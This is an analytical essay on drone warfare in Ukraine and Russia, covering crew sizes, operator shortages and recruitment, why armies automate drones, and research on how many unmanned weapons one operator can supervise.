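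The Air Force responded by paying retention bonuses and training enlisted airmen, as well as officers, to fly the Global Hawk. *Reapers* (Skowronski, 2016) reports that Defense Secretary Ashton Carter also approved cutting the number of patrols to 60 to ease the strain. None of these measures let the aircraft choose their own targets. The United States could fly less when it ran short of operators, which is much harder for an army under attack.

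### The unit behind an FPV drone

A small attack drone needs far fewer people than a Reaper. CSIS's count of three to six for one FPV strike covers only those directly involved in the mission, though. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) sets out the planned staffing of a whole detachment in Rubicon, Russia's elite drone organisation:

| Part of the detachment | People |
|---|---|
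| FPV quadcopters: 30 teams of three or four | 106 |
| Fixed-wing attack drones: 16 teams of four | 72 |
| Reconnaissance and strike: 8 teams of seven | 69 |
| Reconnaissance only: 8 teams of three or five | 35 |
| Detecting and jamming enemy drones | 29 |
| Communications | 15 |
| Command and staff | 39 |
| Explosives, repairs, supply and medical evacuation | 109 |
| **Total** | **474** |

(The figure for explosives, repairs, supply and evacuation is what remains after subtracting the other groups from the total.)

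The 62 drone teams contain 244 people, and the detachment has almost as many people outside the teams. Overall, it needs seven to eight people per team. Rubicon also has more than 1,100 of its roughly 5,000 people in headquarters, research, training and support. They include programmers, specialists who take captured equipment apart, and instructors for other Russian units.

People outside the armed forces do some of the work. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) use "the crew" to mean the military and the volunteers, charities and drone schools that support Ukraine's drone war. A count of soldiers would leave out volunteers who solder drones at home in the evening and who may be too old or ill to serve.

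### Swarmer's crew of three

The Ukrainian-founded company Swarmer makes software that lets several drones divide up an attack. A typical group has three drones, one for reconnaissance and two bombers that can each carry up to 25 small bombs. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the human crew consists of a planner, a navigator and an operator, who marks out the area to search, orders strikes on targets seen in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can call off the mission. The drones' software then determines which of them attacks and when, based on each drone's distance from the target, battery charge and remaining bombs.

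Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that the same kind of mission took nine people without the software. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) gives the same comparison and calls the nine people operators. The crew therefore fell from three people per drone to one. Kupriienko has a commercial interest in this comparison, which also seems to leave out whoever charges the batteries and loads up to 50 bombs.

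If similar software cut every drone team in the Rubicon detachment by two thirds, the teams would shrink from 244 people to about 81. The detachment as a whole would shrink by only about one third, from 474 people to about 311, assuming the work of the other 230 stayed the same.

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, used to need one pilot for each bomber in a mass raid, and a bomber may fly for more than 25 minutes to reach its target. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes route-planning software that flies up to five bombers, with a single pilot connecting to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. A five-bomber raid therefore needs four fewer pilots, but the unit still has to arm and launch all five bombers.

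### Hunting the crews

Drone operators have become scarce in Ukraine partly because they are valuable targets. A trained crew can launch another drone within minutes of losing one, so killing the crew does much more damage than shooting down the drone. The Russian drone unit Rubicon began hunting Ukrainian operators systematically in February 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*. The unit uses radio reconnaissance to locate drones and the people flying them, and other teams then attack.

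Rob Lee, an American military analyst who often visits the Ukrainian front, reported that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its operators in a week. He was relaying what the brigade had told him about one location. He did not say how many operators it had, or how many of those it lost were dead, so the figure is better evidence of how bad a week can get than of the usual rate. A battalion commander in the 93rd Brigade told CNN that his unit lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas within a week in the Kostiantynivka area. Crews that survive such attacks may not have the equipment to keep flying.

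Ukraine also hunts Russian drone crews, and its points system rewards units for killing them. Moving the pilots to the rear would protect them, but not the people who have to bring the drone to its launch site and arm it.

Armies also create local shortages by moving crews between units. Rubicon has permission to take drone teams from ordinary Russian regiments and brigades. When Ukraine expanded its elite drone units, it took many of the best pilots from its own frontline brigades, which weakened those brigades at least for a while. Such transfers don't change the total number of operators, but they can leave an infantry battalion without the crew that was watching the field in front of it.

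### Where the new operators come from

Russia made its drone units a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in November 2025. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Ukrainian equivalent, says Russia's drone force grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May (Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, 2026). According to Panchokha's *Moscow’s Three University Pipelines for Drone War* (2026), Russia wants 165,000 by the end of the year and 210,000 by 2030.

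Training has not kept up with these plans. In July, Russia's deputy defence minister Alexei Krivoruchko acknowledged that only 8,000 recruits had completed training in the first half of the year, when the branch needed about 34,400. If Brovdi's count is right, most of the 28,000 people added by May must have come from other units or not yet finished training. The shortage of trained operators may already affect which drones Russia uses. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told the Institute for the Study of War that Russian forces there still mostly flew radio-controlled FPVs, which Ukraine can jam, because they lacked operators trained to fly drones on fibre-optic cables.

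Russia's defence ministry is recruiting at schools and universities. The Insider's *There’s no catch* (2026) found at least 24 ministry posts about recruiting events there in six months. At a typical event, students try a drone simulator, then hear by video from a former student at the front about pay and academic leave. dekoder's *Russland (zwangs-)rekrutiert Soldaten an Hochschulen* (2026) describes offers of more than €50,000 for two semesters as a drone pilot far from the front, and warns that many students end up as cannon fodder on contracts that do not really end after a year.

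Even younger children are learning to fly drones. In *Russia’s military drone industry is cultivating its next generation of recruits*, Antonova (2026) reports that clubs run by the Russian Drone Racing Federation have spread across the country in four years, and that some coaches say openly that their students go on to the war. From 2027, school leavers who pass a drone-piloting exam will get extra points toward university admission. Older recruits come from a wider range of backgrounds. The Russian battalion Zeus has former students, computer-game enthusiasts and officers from tank units, according to Astrakhan (2026), in *Беспилотный выпуск*.

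Ukraine created a separate drone branch in 2024, but ordinary brigades also have drone crews, so the branch's size would not show how many operators the country has. Ukrainian units compete for recruits much as companies do. Lasar's Group worked in near secrecy for almost four years, then began publicising itself because it needed people and money to grow. Most of its recruits are between 20 and 30, and some have never held a controller when they arrive.

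Many of these recruits could have served elsewhere. A Russian programming student who becomes an FPV pilot, for example, could have been a signaller or engineer instead. But drone units can also attract volunteers who would refuse to join the infantry, which gives the army soldiers it would not otherwise have had.

### A month to become a pilot, half an hour to learn a program

Learning to use a drone with autonomous features takes 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, while training a Reaper crew takes a year. Defense One suggests that future swarms might need only regular soldiers who can describe a mission, instead of highly trained pilots.

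But flying is a small part of what a crew has to learn. In LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war*, the man who built the training programme at Lasar's Group, known as Yuriy-Phoenix, says the full course takes a month. Recruits study aerodynamics, radios, Starlink, battlefield software and how to run a generator. They then fly combat missions under an instructor. RUSI's commentary gives three to four weeks for training operators of traditional remotely piloted weapons.

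People who already have these skills learn new equipment quickly. A bomber pilot who has never flown an FPV can learn to control one within two hours, Phoenix says, and a program that helps pilots drop bombs more accurately takes half an hour to learn. This probably explains much of the difference between the CSIS figure and the month-long course.

Shorter training helps an army that is losing crews. If a brigade loses ten operators a week and training takes four weeks, about 40 people have to be in training at any time to replace them. If training takes a day, only one or two do, and the brigade also needs fewer instructors. A more realistic saving, perhaps a week off the four-week course, would free ten people. The brigade could also draw replacements from its own cooks and drivers, but it would then have to fill their jobs.

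### When total labour falls

Automation can add work as well as remove it. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade, told the defence outlet Oboronka that launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. He did not give numbers. A plausible reason is that the robot needs its own operator, radio link and repairs, whereas a soldier who sets a drone on the ground needs no maintenance crew.

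Software also needs people to keep it working against an enemy who adapts. The analysts Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, quoted in the RUSI commentary, estimate that a drone's software, sensors and radios need updates every six to 12 weeks. *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Army has begun training "robotics technicians" for this kind of work, and that its Special Forces' training chief says autonomy demands more than pilots and mechanics. Arming crews usually grow in step with the fleet, but this labour need not, because one programmer's update can serve thousands of drones.

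Wasting fewer drones may be the best way to reduce the total number of people needed. At CSIS's success rates, a crew needs about seven sorties per hit without autonomous navigation and between one and two with it. Fewer sorties per hit mean less work for everyone, including the people who attach explosives and carry drones to the front. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering says that one automated FPV can replace up to ten simpler drones on difficult missions. Another company, The Fourth Law, says that adding automatic target tracking to a cheap drone makes it two to four times as effective. Both companies sell such equipment. A crew that hits its target sooner will also probably go on to attack another one, so the total amount of work may not fall.

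Drone units can grow even as each strike requires fewer people, and Russia's plan to nearly double its drone force suggests that this is happening. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Swarmer's stated goal is to replace all drone operators. Even if it succeeded, an army would still need people to load, launch, repair and supply the drones, and the number needed would depend on how many drones the army flew.

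Moving people into new jobs helps an army less when those jobs take fit young soldiers it needs in the trenches, as the tank workshops of the First World War did. Russian sources quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* claimed that some companies had only 20 assault infantrymen left, alongside 70 informal drone operators, signallers and evacuation specialists. The defence ministry wanted to bring such informal units under its control, partly to free more men for assaults.

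## Is the shortage of people the cause, or are jamming, speed and price?

Ukraine is short of soldiers and is making its drones more autonomous, but the two facts could be largely unrelated. Russia also jams the links to Ukraine's drones, sends long-range attack drones by the hundred, and has more money to spend. An army in that position might automate even if it had a waiting list of pilots. Each explanation leads to different expectations about who automates, and what:

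| If the main cause is | Who should automate most | What they should automate first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of people | Armies with too few operators | Long flights and surveillance, which take the most operator time | As operators run short |
| Jamming | Armies whose enemies jam well | Navigation and the final approach | After jamming gets worse |
| Speed | Anyone facing missiles or mass drone attacks | Air defence, including the choice of target | When attacks become too fast or too dense for people |
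| Price | Armies that use up weapons in huge numbers | Whatever makes a cheap weapon hit more often | When the electronics become cheap |

The causes overlap. A drone that survives jamming hits more often, so an army spends less money and needs fewer pilots for each hit. Autonomy can therefore reduce the need for pilots even when an army adopted it for another reason. The most informative cases are those where the explanations predict opposite outcomes.

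### Jamming and the final approach

Both Russia and Ukraine have automated a drone's final dive at its target, when the radio link is most likely to fail. This terminal guidance saves the pilot only a few seconds of flying, so an army that cared only about its operators' time would be unlikely to start there. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Russian operators still choose the target, while the drones are increasingly able to pursue it. Russia has far more people than Ukraine, so a small population can't be why Russia automated this step.

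Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* also treats terminal guidance as a response to jamming. The study draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Crews also tried changing their radios. In 2023 FPV drones worked mainly on two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range.

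Price helps to explain the timing. Steckler (2026) points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that American weapons have had automatic target recognition and terminal guidance for decades. The change is that The Fourth Law now sells a guidance module for $300 per drone.

Drones that find their own targets are still expensive. Andrii Chulyk, the chief executive of Sine Engineering, told the outlet Oboronka that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, Euromaidan Press reports. A night FPV that locks on to a target its pilot has chosen costs about $700. Price therefore favours terminal guidance over letting the drone choose its target, unless the more expensive drone replaces several cheap ones.

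### Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming without any autonomy. Each one unreels a glass fibre that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. But each still needs a pilot for the whole flight. If a shortage of operators were the strongest pressure on drone units, they would probably avoid these drones where they could.

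Ukraine's National Guard has done the opposite. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones it uses, up from about 20 percent, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. Steckler reports that Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting more.

Serhii Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser, first documented a Russian fibre-optic FPV in March 2024. Ukrainians copied it a week later, although one manufacturer told Molloy that their company had already built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Cheaper cable then made the drones practical. In January 2026 they typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and some have since reached 40 to 50. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese firm is offering 100-kilometre reels in Russia, but this does not prove that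 anyone has flown a drone that far on one.

The drones have drawbacks that take up crews' time. The spool makes them heavier and slower, and the cable can snag on trees. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by CEPA, an American think tank, said the drones performed very well but took too long to prepare.

Even so, the National Guard's choice is weaker evidence against the shortage explanation than it seems. A short-handed unit needs to reduce the work behind each hit. If a fibre-optic drone takes twice as much crew time as a radio-controlled one, it still saves labour when it hits more than twice as often, which is plausible under heavy jamming. AI-assisted drones, the alternative, were also not very good. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests they regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. The units seem to have chosen fibre-optic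 drones because they worked, even though they needed pilots.

Russia made the same choice with more people available. In Kursk, its fibre-optic drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles than Russia did, according to the Atlantic Council. Serhii Lavrentiev, a Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region, said in May 2026 that 90 percent of the drones Russia used for attacks in his area were fibre-optic (Gwara Media, 2026). This seems to conflict with the account of the Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv, which said the Russians there still mostly flew radio-controlled drones because they lacked operators trained on fibre-optic ones. The two Ukrainian units may have faced different Russian units. If the brigade is right, a shortage of trained people led Russia to use jam-proof drones less, rather than to use more autonomy.

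### Interceptors and the speed of an attack

Speed is the best reason to take a person out of the decision to fire. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without a sailor approving the shot. The Navy put the gun on ships with crews of hundreds, so there were enough people to approve each shot, but an anti-ship missile can leave them only seconds to do so.

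The Cipher Brief makes a similar case for Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, arguing that requiring a person to approve every interception during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than supervised autonomy would. But this is an opinion piece about what the drone is for, so it is weak evidence of how crews use it.

Most of the drones Ukraine has to intercept are also much slower than missiles. A propeller-driven Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, or three kilometres a minute. If radar picks it up 30 kilometres away, the defenders have about ten minutes, easily enough for a person to choose it as a target. Speed matters more in the last seconds of the chase, when a small delay makes the interceptor miss, and more crews would not help with that. It also matters more when dozens of Shaheds arrive together,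 and more crews would help then.

With an interceptor from the Ukrainian company MaXon Systems, the operator follows targets on a screen, selects one and orders the attack. The software then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed drone and hits it. The operator can cancel at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. DroneXL (2026) describes the operator's part as pressing two buttons, and dates the first confirmed combat interceptions to 8 June 2026.

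Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that MaXon's technology automates 95 percent of the interception cycle. The ministry doesn't explain how it arrived at that number, and the other 5 percent includes choosing the target. MaXon has therefore automated the flying, which takes skill and time, but left the choice of target to a person, whereas a strict version of the speed argument implies automating that choice too.

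The ministry says the purpose is to respond faster to mass attacks. The sales pitch is more about saving labour. Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026) describes the product as "shifting interception from pilot workload to software execution". One crew can launch several interceptors without a skilled pilot, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit*. Both motives are believable, but almost all the evidence for them comes from officials and a company that sells interceptors.

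In 2026 Fedorov said that the number of Shaheds Russia launched was growing by 35 percent a month. At that rate, the number would more than triple in four months (1.35⁴ ≈ 3.3). A force that needs one pilot for each interceptor in the air would have to triple its pilots in that time, or automate. The size of the attack causes this shortage of operators, so even a country with a high birth rate would face it.

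Price explains the switch from missiles to interceptors better than it explains autonomy. Shooting down a Shahed with an interceptor drone costs less than a twenty-fifth as much as using a Western missile, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. But interceptors cost between $1,000 and $5,000, by Molloy's figures, so MaXon's price of about $3,500 is within the usual range. Ukraine could have made most of the saving with interceptors flown by human pilots, and it started with those in 2024.

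The word "autonomous" is also partly advertising here. In July 2026, RBC-Ukraine presented the Litavr as the world's first fully autonomous interceptor of its type, able to take off and chase a target by itself. Euromaidan Press' *Newly-announced Litavr interceptor is a model microcosm of Ukraine’s drone innovation programs* explains that the defence ministry describes less autonomy, with the pilot controlling the speed on the final stretch and the drone doing the rest.

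Air defence has clearer cases of autonomy. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, a $150,000 turret with a heavy machine gun, detects, tracks and engages drones by itself, according to a summary by the U.S. Army (2026). Its short range leaves little time for a person to respond. In Sweden, which is at peace and is not losing drone crews, Nordic Air Defence has demonstrated an interceptor that can work without a radio link. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* (2026) relies on the company's account of the test. A weapon that works without a radio link makes sense against jamming however many operators an army has.

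### Long flights and long watches

The shortage explanation is strongest for reconnaissance, which Chulyk says accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy. With his company's module, a small Mavic quadcopter flies to an observation point, watches for 30 to 40 minutes and comes back. The pilot only turns the camera, so one operator can run several drones. A cable would have overcome the jamming without freeing the operator. Much the same is true of the bombers of Lasar's Group, whose pilots used to spend most of a raid in transit.

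Chulyk sells these modules, and his figure is an estimate of demand, not a count of orders. Reconnaissance drones lose their radio links too, so jamming must account for some of that demand. But the only apparent reason to have one person run several reconnaissance drones is to use fewer people.

The shortage of people doesn't explain ground robots well. Supply trips take up hours of an operator's time, so an army short of operators should have a strong reason to automate the driving. But robots made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid still drive themselves only over short stretches without a link, and then the operator takes over again. Flying is easier to automate because the sky has fewer obstacles, and software could fly long before it could drive through mud. What armies automate first depends at least as much on how easy a task is to automate as on how much labour that would save.

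### Armies with more people

Comparing Ukraine with the United States cannot settle the question, because Ukraine faces more pressure from all four possible causes. Russia is a better comparison, since it faces similar jamming but has many more soldiers. It has adopted terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable, and it fields the V2U drone, which reportedly selects its own targets. This is strong evidence against the idea that a small population leads to autonomy. It is weaker evidence against a shortage of operators as the cause, because Russia has recruited drone crews faster than it can train them.

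Competition with the United States is a more likely motive for China's interest in military AI than a lack of soldiers. China has about two million active troops, more than any other country, and has not fought a major war since 1979. Yet it said in a 2019 defence white paper that war was becoming "intelligentised", its term for warfare built around AI.

American officials have rarely cited a lack of soldiers either. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, by Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, lists the Pentagon's stated aims for AI as protecting its people and allies and making operations more affordable, effective and fast. Recruitment figures give a rough test of whether a shortage of soldiers also played a part. The U.S. Army fell about 15,000 recruits short of its goal in 2022 and missed it again in 2023, then met its goals in 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon remained interested in drones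 when recruitment recovered, and went on to offer more than $1 billion in contracts under a new programme, Drone Dominance.

A fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter won that programme's first round with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entry. So the United States, which has plenty of money and no manpower shortage like Ukraine's, also gave its top score to a drone that a pilot controls through a cable.

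An army that has a motive to automate may still fail to do so. In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator Initiative, which was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said it would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. By August 2025 the initiative had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each.

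Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, that bureaucracy was a main cause. The initiative had no budget line, so it depended on money from the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee from the services picked the aircraft. One office then managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its munition.

Testing also takes years. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after the contract and was cleared for operations six years later. Ukraine has cut its approval process for unmanned systems to as little as two weeks. It can do this because its drones are cheap and soldiers stop using the bad ones.

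American crews also have to trust the software and get permission to use it. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited an hour for clearance to attack, and using a drone that flies itself would not have shortened the wait. The Atlantic Council wants the Pentagon to clarify who has authority over an AI system throughout its life.

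Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent would remove most of these obstacles, but not the technical and industrial ones. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the U.S. Army War College, argues that constraints have led America's adversaries to build deadlier forces than Western abundance allows. If that is right, a lack of soldiers is one of several useful constraints, and a lack of money or time might have much the same effect.

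### How much of each step shortage explains

The evidence doesn't support exact percentages, so the shares below are judgements. They cover both steps of the argument, the shift from soldiers to unmanned weapons and the shift from operators to autonomy.

| Change | Share due to a shortage of people | Other causes | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robots replace soldiers on supply runs | Large, though the wish to save lives would be enough by itself | Danger on the routes | Ukrainian officials and units |
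| FPV drones take over from artillery | Small to moderate | Lack of shells, low price | Officials, outside analysts |
| Software takes over long flights and watches | Probably more than half | Jamming | Mostly manufacturers |
| Software takes over the final approach | Small | Jamming, cheap electronics | Interviews, and similar choices by Russia |
| Software flies interceptors | Perhaps half, because attacks are so large | Speed of the final chase | Almost entirely officials and manufacturers |
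| Software chooses the target | Very small so far | Speed, lost links | A few reports on a few weapons |

A shortage of people therefore explains the use of unmanned weapons better than the use of autonomous ones. It has the most influence on reconnaissance, where many drones are unarmed, and the least on the choice of target, at least while each operator has only one drone.

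## How many weapons can one person control, and what does a human decision cost?

In one-to-many control, one operator supervises several unmanned weapons at once, so each weapon gets only part of their attention. In a RUSI commentary, Richard Drake calls human attention the bottleneck in drone warfare. He wants operators to set objectives and authorise attacks while software flies the drones. How many weapons an operator can handle this way depends mainly on how long each one can go without help and how long the help takes.

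### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the largest number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two lengths of time. The neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and give the order. The formula is:

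fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works by itself for ten minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of attention. During those ten minutes the operator can attend to five other robots, so the fan-out is 10 / 2 + 1 = 6. A hand-flown FPV drone has a neglect time of almost zero, so its fan-out is one.

Olsen and Goodrich knew that a high fan-out can be misleading. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it has a longer neglect time but does no more work. Adding robots also lengthens each interaction, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. And a robot that runs unattended for hours may still take up much of its designer's time if the designer has to keep reprogramming it.

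The formula also assumes that robots ask for help one at a time. If three ask together, two of them have to wait. A robot may wait even longer if the operator has lost track of it and doesn't notice that it needs anything. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, and her colleague Paul Mitchell therefore added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

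If the robot in the example waits three minutes on average, its fan-out falls from six to three.

### Steering robots one by one

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared these formulas with people's performance. Twelve people each directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots through an unfamiliar maze. They had eight minutes to collect as many objects as possible and get every robot out before the maze "blew up". To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a video.

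People collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best number was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot matters. With six or eight robots, people collected only about three more objects than with two, though many of those objects were deeper in the maze. As the number of robots grew, people became worse at choosing which one to help next.

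None of the formulas consistently predicted four to six robots. The formula that leaves out waiting time gave a higher fan-out when Crandall and Cummings took their measurements from sessions with more robots. People with only two robots had time to interfere with them, which shortened the measured neglect time. Including waiting time made the estimates steadier, but they were too low.

More recently, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found an error in the other direction, with the two most common formulas overestimating how many robots a person can handle. The paper distinguishes the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further the achieved fan-out falls below what the robot's abilities allow. For example, an operator who trusts the robot too little checks it too early, and one who trusts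 it too much leaves it stuck. These results make the formulas more useful for comparing ways to organise a mission than for deciding how many pilots a brigade needs.

For weapons, the number also depends on which decisions the operator keeps. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed nine simulation studies in which one person controlled between one and 12 vehicles. When software helped with navigation and a person approved its proposed actions, the number settled at four or five. In one simulated mission against air defences, performance fell sharply when one person controlled more than about five combat drones, and the best number was two to four when the model included delays and missed targets.

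The review's highest number of weapons per person, 12, came from a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Cummings and colleagues classify it as a study in which a person still approved what the software proposed for each mission. The missiles navigated entirely by themselves, so the operator had no other tasks. This suggests that automating the flying can let one person control considerably more weapons while still approving attacks. The evidence is tentative because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards to studies that had measured different things.

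Approval can also lead to better results than a veto. In one of the reviewed experiments, people controlling up to four drones performed best when the software had to wait for their consent, and worse when it went ahead unless they objected.

### One person and a hundred robots

The largest trials were part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, at an army training site at Fort Campbell, one team sent small ground robots and drones through a mock town. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team had 183 machines, 139 of them aerial, although it had hoped for at least 250. More than a hundred operated at once under a single "swarm commander", who wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table.

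The commander picked a task, such as surveying a building, and adjusted it, but did not steer the robots. Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview with project roboticist Julie Adams, compares the job to a quarterback choosing a play. Software selected suitable robots nearby for the task and planned their routes. When a drone's battery ran low, it automatically requested a replacement.

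In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They measured the workload of the team's two commanders with body sensors, and their algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates. According to Adams, overload lasted three to five minutes at a time and typically came in stressful situations, such as a day with gusts of 29 miles an hour.

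This is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots on a search, but weak evidence about whether one person can decide on a hundred attacks, because the trial removed most of the difficulty of identifying a target. Printed square codes stood for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot read the code, looked up its meaning, and could then "neutralise" an enemy over Bluetooth. Nobody had to judge from a shaky video whether a man was carrying a rifle or a spade. Another limit is that the study was about the commander's workload, and a person who doesn't feel overloaded can still approve bad targets.

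The single commander also had a lot of help on the ground, and Adams recalls charging batteries herself. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, divides the human work into five roles: a commander who plans the mission but does not directly command the swarm, an operator who does, a "swarm health engineer", a field operations officer and field support staff.

A later study with the drone-delivery company Wing had a similar result. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six of Wing's pilots each supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour sessions, one with about 30 drones in the air and one with about 76. A computer model had predicted overload in both cases, but the pilots' measured workload mostly stayed normal and did not differ significantly between the two sessions.

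Six pilots are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The pilots also had little to do for any single drone, because Wing's aircraft handle most surprises themselves. Their main decision was when to pause the whole system. A pilot who is comfortable with 76 drones can still miss important information. When the weather report changed to high winds or low cloud, some pilots took a while to notice, and a few still had not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them more than two minutes later.

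The number of drones in a battle can also change suddenly, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes online with 34 people. In each seven-second clip, between four and 24 coloured drones crossed the screen and one vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, people did worse after an increase and better after a decrease. They note that software could do most of this monitoring in practice, and that no single limit applies to every swarm.

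The studies give such different numbers largely because people were making different decisions:

| Study | Machines per person | What the person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Crandall and Cummings | 4 to 6 | Where each robot should go |
| Combat-drone simulations reviewed by Cummings and colleagues | 4 to 5 | Whether to accept proposed actions |
| OFFSET trial, Adams and colleagues | More than 100 | Which task a group of robots should do |
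| Wing trial, Adams and colleagues | About 76 | When to pause all deliveries |

The OFFSET number is therefore the wrong one for a mission in which a person must examine each target. Four to six per person is a more sensible starting point, although software that does all the flying might raise it.

### A raid with five bombers

The formula can be applied to the raids of Lasar's Group, in which one pilot looks after up to five bombers. Euromaidan Press reports that the targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site. Assume that each bomber flies 25 minutes each way and needs four minutes of the pilot's attention to line up the strike.

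With one pilot for each bomber, a pilot spends 25 minutes on each leg and four minutes lining up the strike, or 54 minutes in total, so five bombers take 270 minutes of pilot time. If software flies both legs, one pilot can handle all five bombers, spending four minutes on each, or 20 minutes in total. This cuts pilot time by 93 percent, and a person still lines up every strike.

Each bomber can go 50 minutes without attention, so the simple formula gives a fan-out of 50 / 4 + 1 = 13.5. This is the maximum for a pilot who never rests and whose bombers arrive at perfect intervals. Thirteen bombers would keep the pilot occupied for 52 minutes out of every 54.

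If all five bombers reach their targets together, the pilot can deal with only one at a time. The second waits four minutes and the last waits 16, circling within reach of Russian guns and interceptors and using up its battery. The average wait is eight minutes. With Cummings's correction, the fan-out is 50 / (4 + 8) + 1, or about 5.2. This is close to the five bombers that Lasar's Group uses, but the match may be a coincidence because the four minutes are an assumption.

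The unit could avoid the queue by launching the bombers four minutes apart, so that each arrives as the pilot finishes with the one before. This would spread the strikes over 20 minutes and give the Russians at the last target more warning. Alternatively, the unit could assign more pilots. Two pilots would reduce the longest wait to eight minutes, and three would reduce it to four. A commander who wants all the bombs to fall at once still needs five pilots.

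The saving also depends on what the pilot does between strikes. With staggered launches, the raid lasts 70 minutes from the first take-off to the last landing. If the pilot watches the map throughout, the raid uses 70 pilot-minutes. It uses only 20 if the pilot can spend the other 50 on other work, such as another raid. Even 70 is about a quarter of the original 270, though these figures count only the pilots' time.

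Short flights benefit much less. Suppose software flies an FPV drone for ten minutes to its area, and the pilot then needs three minutes to find and choose a target. The fan-out is 10 / 3 + 1, or a little over four, and any time drones spend waiting for the pilot lowers it. Bombers and reconnaissance drones are better suited to one-to-many control because so much of their flight time requires no decisions.

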